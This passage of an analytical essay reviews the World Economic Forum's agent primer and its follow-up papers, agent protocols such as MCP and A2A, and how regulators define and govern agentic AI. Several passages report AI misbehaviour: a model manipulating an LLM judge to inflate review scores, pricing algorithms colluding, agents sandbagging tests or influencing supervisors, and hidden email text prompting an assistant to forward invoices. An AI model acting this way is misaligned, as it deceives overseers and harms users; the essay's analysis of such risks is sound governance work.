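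Both problems can arise without a malfunction. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A car's agent could do the same with parking spaces. They also describe a benchmark in which LLMs shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Pricing algorithms can learn that collusion is profitable without any developer intending it. German petrol stations began to adopt such algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with two competitors the algorithms raised margins by 28%.

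Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI gets better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. If they are right, two of the five failures in the 2025 paper will tend to become less of a problem, and the paper omits the two that may get worse.

Supervision by another agent is not a complete answer, because the supervisor can itself be a target of manipulation. The 2025 paper foresees "auditor" agents that check other agents, and warns against relying on them too much. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on documents that mentioned how to manipulate LLMs, then asked it for film reviews that would score as high as possible. It tried to manipulate an LLM judge in 4% of cases, and got scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10, but it never tried to manipulate a human judge. The model was old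 and weak and had just been trained on descriptions of the trick, so the 4% rate is weak evidence about current systems.

### The "to-be-determined" protocols

The primer predicted that agents would coordinate through human language or "to-be-determined AI agent protocols". It doesn't mention the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a relevant protocol that Anthropic had launched in November 2024, about three weeks before the primer came out. The omission is forgivable, because MCP was so new and connects agents to tools and data, not to each other.

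Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the non-profit Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). In September 2025 Google added the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the 2025 paper describes as a way to make auditable payments within limits the user sets.

MCP, A2A and AP2 could work together when a car needs a parking space. The car's agent sends a request to an MCP server, which looks up the free spaces in a database and returns the answer. To reserve one, the agent reads the car park's "agent card", a structured description of what the car park's agent can do and how to contact it. It then sends that agent the task through A2A. AP2 handles the fee, up to the driver's limit.

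All three are predefined protocols, so the industry chose predictability over flexibility in the trade-off the primer describes. It still kept some flexibility, because A2A fixes the format of a message but allows the content to be ordinary language.

MCP is clearly in heavy use by late 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, cites Anthropic's figure of more than 700 million monthly downloads of its software kits, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Tool calls by agents are a better measure of use, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

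The evidence for A2A is weaker. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced more than 150 supporting organisations and some production use. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave the figure as "over 150". Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud services, but neither announcement gives the number of messages or tasks. So there is good evidence that agents use tools through a shared protocol, but much less evidence that agents from different owners regularly deal with each other.

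Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation had fewer than 40 members when it launched in December 2025, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported, and 305 by October 2026. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the foundation.

But new protocols keep arriving. Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) lists three that share the initials ACP, and the 2025 paper mentions a fourth. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Branscombe that the field was in a "land grab". Some of these protocols do different jobs and can coexist. Several overlap in payments, where PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic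 protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that these companies are already working to make their protocols compatible.

### What a shared protocol doesn't settle

A2A has supported signed agent cards since March 2026. A signature can show who issued a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent behaves as the card describes or that its user approved a given purchase. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that writes login standards, so it has an interest in this argument, but the card industry has found a similar gap. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely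 exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is still developing a framework for doing so.

Connections also give attackers more ways in. The 2025 paper advises companies to treat every interaction between agents as untrusted until they have checked identity, permissions and context. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the July 2026 version of MCP tightened its rules on authorisation. But an agent with permission to use a database can still get false data from it, and the parking service that reported imaginary spaces could have passed all of these checks.

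Protocols do even less to resolve conflicting goals. They let a car and a car park negotiate, but they don't determine what outcome is fair. They may even make collusion easier, since one proposal for preventing it, discussed by Hammond and colleagues, is to restrict the channels through which agents communicate. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, so a car park with free spaces may lose customers if it is missing from the directory.

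Even the people who write the standards haven't settled who is accountable for an agent's actions. In October 2026 Mazin Gilbert, director of the Agentic AI Foundation, said that new members were asking how agents prove their identity, how anyone verifies their actions, and "who is accountable when one acts on their behalf" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Gilbert's answer was open standards, which is plausible for identity and verification, but accountability also depends on law and contracts.

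Hammond and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that companies would build communication protocols with little outside encouragement, because agents that can communicate are more valuable to customers. They expected companies to invest too little in tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents, and suggested that governments might have to support these tools.

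## What have policymakers and the Forum done with the primer since?

Several public bodies have published papers on AI agents since the primer came out, but those papers show almost no sign of its influence. Singapore's framework comes closest, but it cites the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper, not the primer. The Forum itself has made more use of the primer, building a method for authorising agents on the distinction between autonomy and authority, which the primer introduced but hardly used.

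### Early reception

The early coverage was mostly uncritical. The Innovator interviewed Cathy Li, who co-wrote the primer, and the governance digest The Living Library listed it by quoting the World Economic Forum's abstract. The boldest claim came from the marketing news site PPC Land, whose article *World Economic Forum outlines opportunities and risks of autonomous AI agents* called the primer the "first major institutional effort" to categorise autonomous AI systems and analyse their implications.

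That claim doesn't hold up. The notes to DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by four UK regulators, list two relevant works from 2023: OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* and an academic paper on the harms of increasingly agentic algorithms. The primer's main sources, by Gabriel and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, also predate it. Perhaps "institutional" is meant to exclude companies and academics, but that makes the claim much narrower. PPC Land also seems to have dropped the claim, since the timeline in its later article, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, includes a Google white paper on agents from September 2024 but leaves out the primer.

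Stephen Downes, a commentator on education technology, thought the primer was useful as a common vocabulary. That better describes its purpose, and the World Economic Forum now credits it with having "established shared definitions". But few people outside the Forum seem to share them. Singapore's framework notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reached the same conclusion in *Agentic AI* (August 2026), and the official frameworks that Osmond and Jego compared also disagree on the definition.

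### Who cites it?

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the country's framework at the Forum's Davos meeting on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The choice of venue tells us nothing about whether Singapore drew on the primer. The footnotes are better evidence. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, cites the 2025 paper for three points:

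- Software agents are not new, and some of them follow fixed rules.
- It is "generally helpful to distinguish" what an agent is permitted to do from how far it decides for itself.
- Agents that interact can fail in ways that a single agent doesn't.

The first two points were already in the primer, so its ideas may well have reached Singapore second-hand. But IMDA also cites dozens of other sources, including Singapore's cyber security agency, Anthropic and McKinsey, and could have found the same ideas there.

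In the UK there isn't even an indirect link to the primer. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, has published a report on agentic AI. Many of the 28 notes in its introduction cite company announcements, and none cite the Forum. Another chapter, *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, doesn't mention the Forum either. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum took its definitions from older work, including the Russell and Norvig textbook that was the source of the primer's four types of agent.

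It is unclear whether the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has used the primer. Its paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, compares existing definitions from 18 sources. Neither the OECD's own summary nor PPC Land's long account mentions the primer, but they don't list all 18 sources, so it could be among them. Other documents, such as those from the EU or the US government, could also cite it.

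Officials had little part in writing the primer, which acknowledges only one, Francis Bilodeau, an associate deputy minister in Canada. Canada's delegation and fifteen others later commented on the OECD paper, but nothing shows that Bilodeau or anyone else brought the primer into that process.

Similar wording is even weaker evidence of the primer's influence. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. This is very close to the primer's definition, but also to the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Stuart Russell contributed to the OECD paper, so the similarity may come from the textbook rather than the primer.

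### Is an email assistant "agentic AI"?

If a company has an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies, both the primer and the OECD would call it an AI agent. People disagree about whether it counts as "agentic AI".

| Source | What counts as agentic AI | Does one email assistant count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods | No |
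| DRCF | Systems of agents that behave and interact autonomously | No |
| IMDA | Systems that use agents to plan over several steps | Yes, if it plans its work |
| ICO | A language model or similar model connected to tools | Yes, if it can use the mailbox |

The last row conflicts with the second even though the ICO is one of the four regulators behind the DRCF. The DRCF acknowledges this and says it isn't trying to agree a common definition.

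The OECD's term "agentic AI" is closest to what the primer calls an agent system. The primer also has a separate term, "multi-agent systems", that covers agents with rival owners. The OECD's two definitions leave no obvious place for these, so the primer's vocabulary is better on this point.

The OECD is more precise about autonomy than the primer. PPC Land describes its four levels. At the lowest, the assistant would suggest a reply and leave the rest to the employee. At the second, it would send a reply only after the employee approved it. At the third, it would send the reply unless the employee stopped it, and at the highest it would send it without any human involvement. The primer's definition of autonomy doesn't separate the middle two levels, even though an email that comes up while the employee is at lunch would be held at the second level and sent at the third.

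### Singapore's four parts

IMDA's framework gives companies advice under four headings. All four have some counterpart in the primer, but the resemblance is mostly one of topic.

| Part of the framework | What IMDA recommends | Closest idea in the primer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit risk in advance | Give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and an identity of its own | Risk depends on where an agent is used |
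| Human accountability | Allocate duties within the company and in contracts with suppliers; require approval for important actions | A human in the loop "at appropriate steps" |
| Technical controls | Test whole sequences of actions, release agents gradually, then monitor them | Behavioural monitoring with thresholds and alerts |
| User responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact; train staff who oversee it | Public education |

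The difference in detail matters most for human approval. The primer does not define "appropriate steps", but IMDA lists them: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median), and anything the user wants to approve personally.

IMDA also gives companies a way to assess an agent's risk, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Access to sensitive data, permission to change data and irreversible actions make the harm worse. Autonomy and complex tasks make an error more likely, while contact with outside systems raises both likelihood and severity. To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be moved, with one that emails people outside the company, who may read a message before anyone can correct it.

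Existing login systems are mostly designed for one person with a fixed set of permissions, so they work badly for an agent that acts for several people or creates sub-agents. IMDA acknowledges that it can't yet solve this problem. As an interim rule, it suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 update to the framework that added new practices and real case studies. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback and that the case studies involve PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others.

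The primer is broader than these papers in its concern with society as a whole. IMDA discusses work mainly as a training problem, because agents may take over the simple tasks from which new staff learn. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explicitly excludes job losses and "collective disempowerment", and the DRCF keeps to risks that its members have the power to address. These limits are reasonable for each body, but as a result none of these bodies has taken up the primer's questions about jobs and dependence on agents.

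The UK regulators haven't endorsed the primer's call for new ways to govern agents either. All four agree that existing rules cover agents, and that a company remains responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its software is. The DRCF's paper isn't a statement of policy, and it considers new tools for monitoring agents. But it starts from the position that the law already applies, which is more useful for a company to know than that governance needs to evolve.

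### The 2025 paper: sorting agents by risk

The Forum published its 2025 paper in response to the rapid adoption of agents. It reports that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years, and that most organisations are unsure how to evaluate and govern them. The paper classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, then adds evaluation, risk assessment and safeguards that increase with the risk.

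This improves on the primer's four types, which describe how an agent chooses its actions but not how closely a company should watch it. The email assistant's role, for example, is to answer customers. Its autonomy is low because an employee sends every reply, its wording is only partly predictable, and its context is a mailbox full of personal data. If the company lets it send the replies itself, its role and predictability stay the same, and it is still the same type of agent in the primer's scheme. But its autonomy rises sharply, and a mistake now reaches the customer before any employee sees it, so it needs stronger safeguards.

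The baseline safeguards also include agent identifiers, which the primer left out. These identifiers would let the company tell whether an email signed with the employee's name came from the employee or the assistant.

### The 2026 playbook: written permission to act

After classifying the assistant, a company still has to decide whether to let it send emails. The World Economic Forum addresses that question in its third paper on agents, a playbook from May 2026. The Forum reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The same agent needs a second profile if the company uses it in another workflow.

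The profile has seven sections. Here is how a company might fill them in for the email assistant:

| Section | While it drafts | Before it may send |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Drafts replies about deliveries; a named manager owns it | Sends replies about deliveries; complaints still go to a person |
| B. Operating context | Customer mailbox, order records, UK customers | The same, plus the outgoing mail system |
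| C. Authority and consequential events | May read and draft; may not send | May send routine replies; needs approval to offer a refund |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Its account cannot send mail | Its account can send, with an hourly limit and an off switch |
| E. Evidence and promotion gates | Tests on old emails; a target for accurate drafts | Proof that live drafts met the target |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Records of drafts and employees' corrections | Records of every email sent, with alerts for odd patterns |
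| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | The manager and a risk owner approve drafting | Both approve sending and set a date for review |

The company completes the profile in three phases. It designs the limits, builds and tests them before release, then monitors the agent in use. It must meet set requirements before moving to the next phase. After release, giving the agent more authority requires new evidence in section E and new approvals in section G, so nobody should be able to turn on sending only because recent drafts looked good.

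Section D is probably the most valuable part. The playbook recommends putting limits where they are hard to bypass, such as in an account's permissions. An instruction in the prompt not to send emails is much weaker. For example, a customer's message might contain hidden text telling the assistant to forward ten invoices to a stranger. If the assistant's account can't send mail, the worst result is a strange draft, but if it can, the same mistake causes a data breach.

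The playbook also has a rule for agents that call other agents. The called agent may do only what both of them have permission to do:

effective permissions = caller's permissions ∩ called agent's permissions

Suppose a calendar agent is allowed to read the diary and draft emails, and it calls the email assistant, which is allowed to read the mailbox, draft emails and send them. Drafting is the only permission they share, so the calendar agent can't get an email sent through the email assistant. Limiting agents to shared permissions settles less when the two agents belong to different companies with different approval rules. The playbook calls such conflicts an emerging challenge and offers no general way to resolve them.

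### Will it work?

The World Economic Forum is more candid about human oversight in the playbook than in the primer. People who approve hundreds of emails a day get tired and start to trust the agent, so approval can become a formality. The Forum suggests rotating the approvers and testing them with cases where the right answer is known. A company could, for example, slip a few bad drafts into the queue and see who approves them.

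The playbook also returns to deception, which the primer had defined without offering a specific remedy. It advises companies to watch for agents that deliberately do badly in tests or try to influence what their supervisors see. That is sensible, but the playbook doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to tell deliberate failure from ordinary failure.

The larger problem is that the playbook gives no results from companies that have used the profile, though it lists faster deployment and lower risk among the outcomes the profile is "intended to deliver". The Forum describes the profile as an early contribution that will need revision. A small firm might reasonably ask whether seven sections and repeated sign-offs are worth it for an email assistant, though under the playbook the level of detail should depend on the risk.

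Capgemini's role also deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Substantive criticism of the primer is hard to find, and criticism of having a consultancy as co-author is even harder. All three of the primer's Capgemini authors also worked on the playbook, and the head of Capgemini Invent co-signed its foreword. A method that needs workshops, documentation and regular reviews creates the kind of work that consultancies sell. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice bad, but it is a reason to want independent evidence that the profile reduces harm. The playbook tells companies to check first whether they need an agent at all, and to prefer simpler software when every step can be fixed in advance, which suggests it was not written only to sell agents.

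The Forum and Singapore now cite each other. The playbook claims that both its own framework and Singapore's set different expectations for different deployment settings, especially where no single party is in control. That is a generous reading of the January version of Singapore's framework, which separates internal from external systems and discusses contracts with suppliers but has nothing like the playbook's three tiers. The agreement between the two documents therefore supports either one less than it seems to.

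### A narrower audience

The primer addressed business leaders and policymakers. The 2025 paper offers guidance to leaders who are adopting agents, and the playbook is for "practitioners who are piloting, evaluating and deploying" them. The narrower audience has made the advice much more practical. A manager can use the playbook, but not the primer, to decide whether an assistant should send emails. The Forum covered agentic AI in government in a separate report in April 2026.

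The drawback is that the later papers treat governance mostly as self-regulation by companies. The company writes the profile, chooses the tests and signs the approval. The playbook suggests that parts of the profile could help show compliance with the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, and that agents might one day carry a "passport" that other organisations can check. But it doesn't propose giving the customers who receive the assistant's emails a right to see the profile, or having a regulator inspect it.
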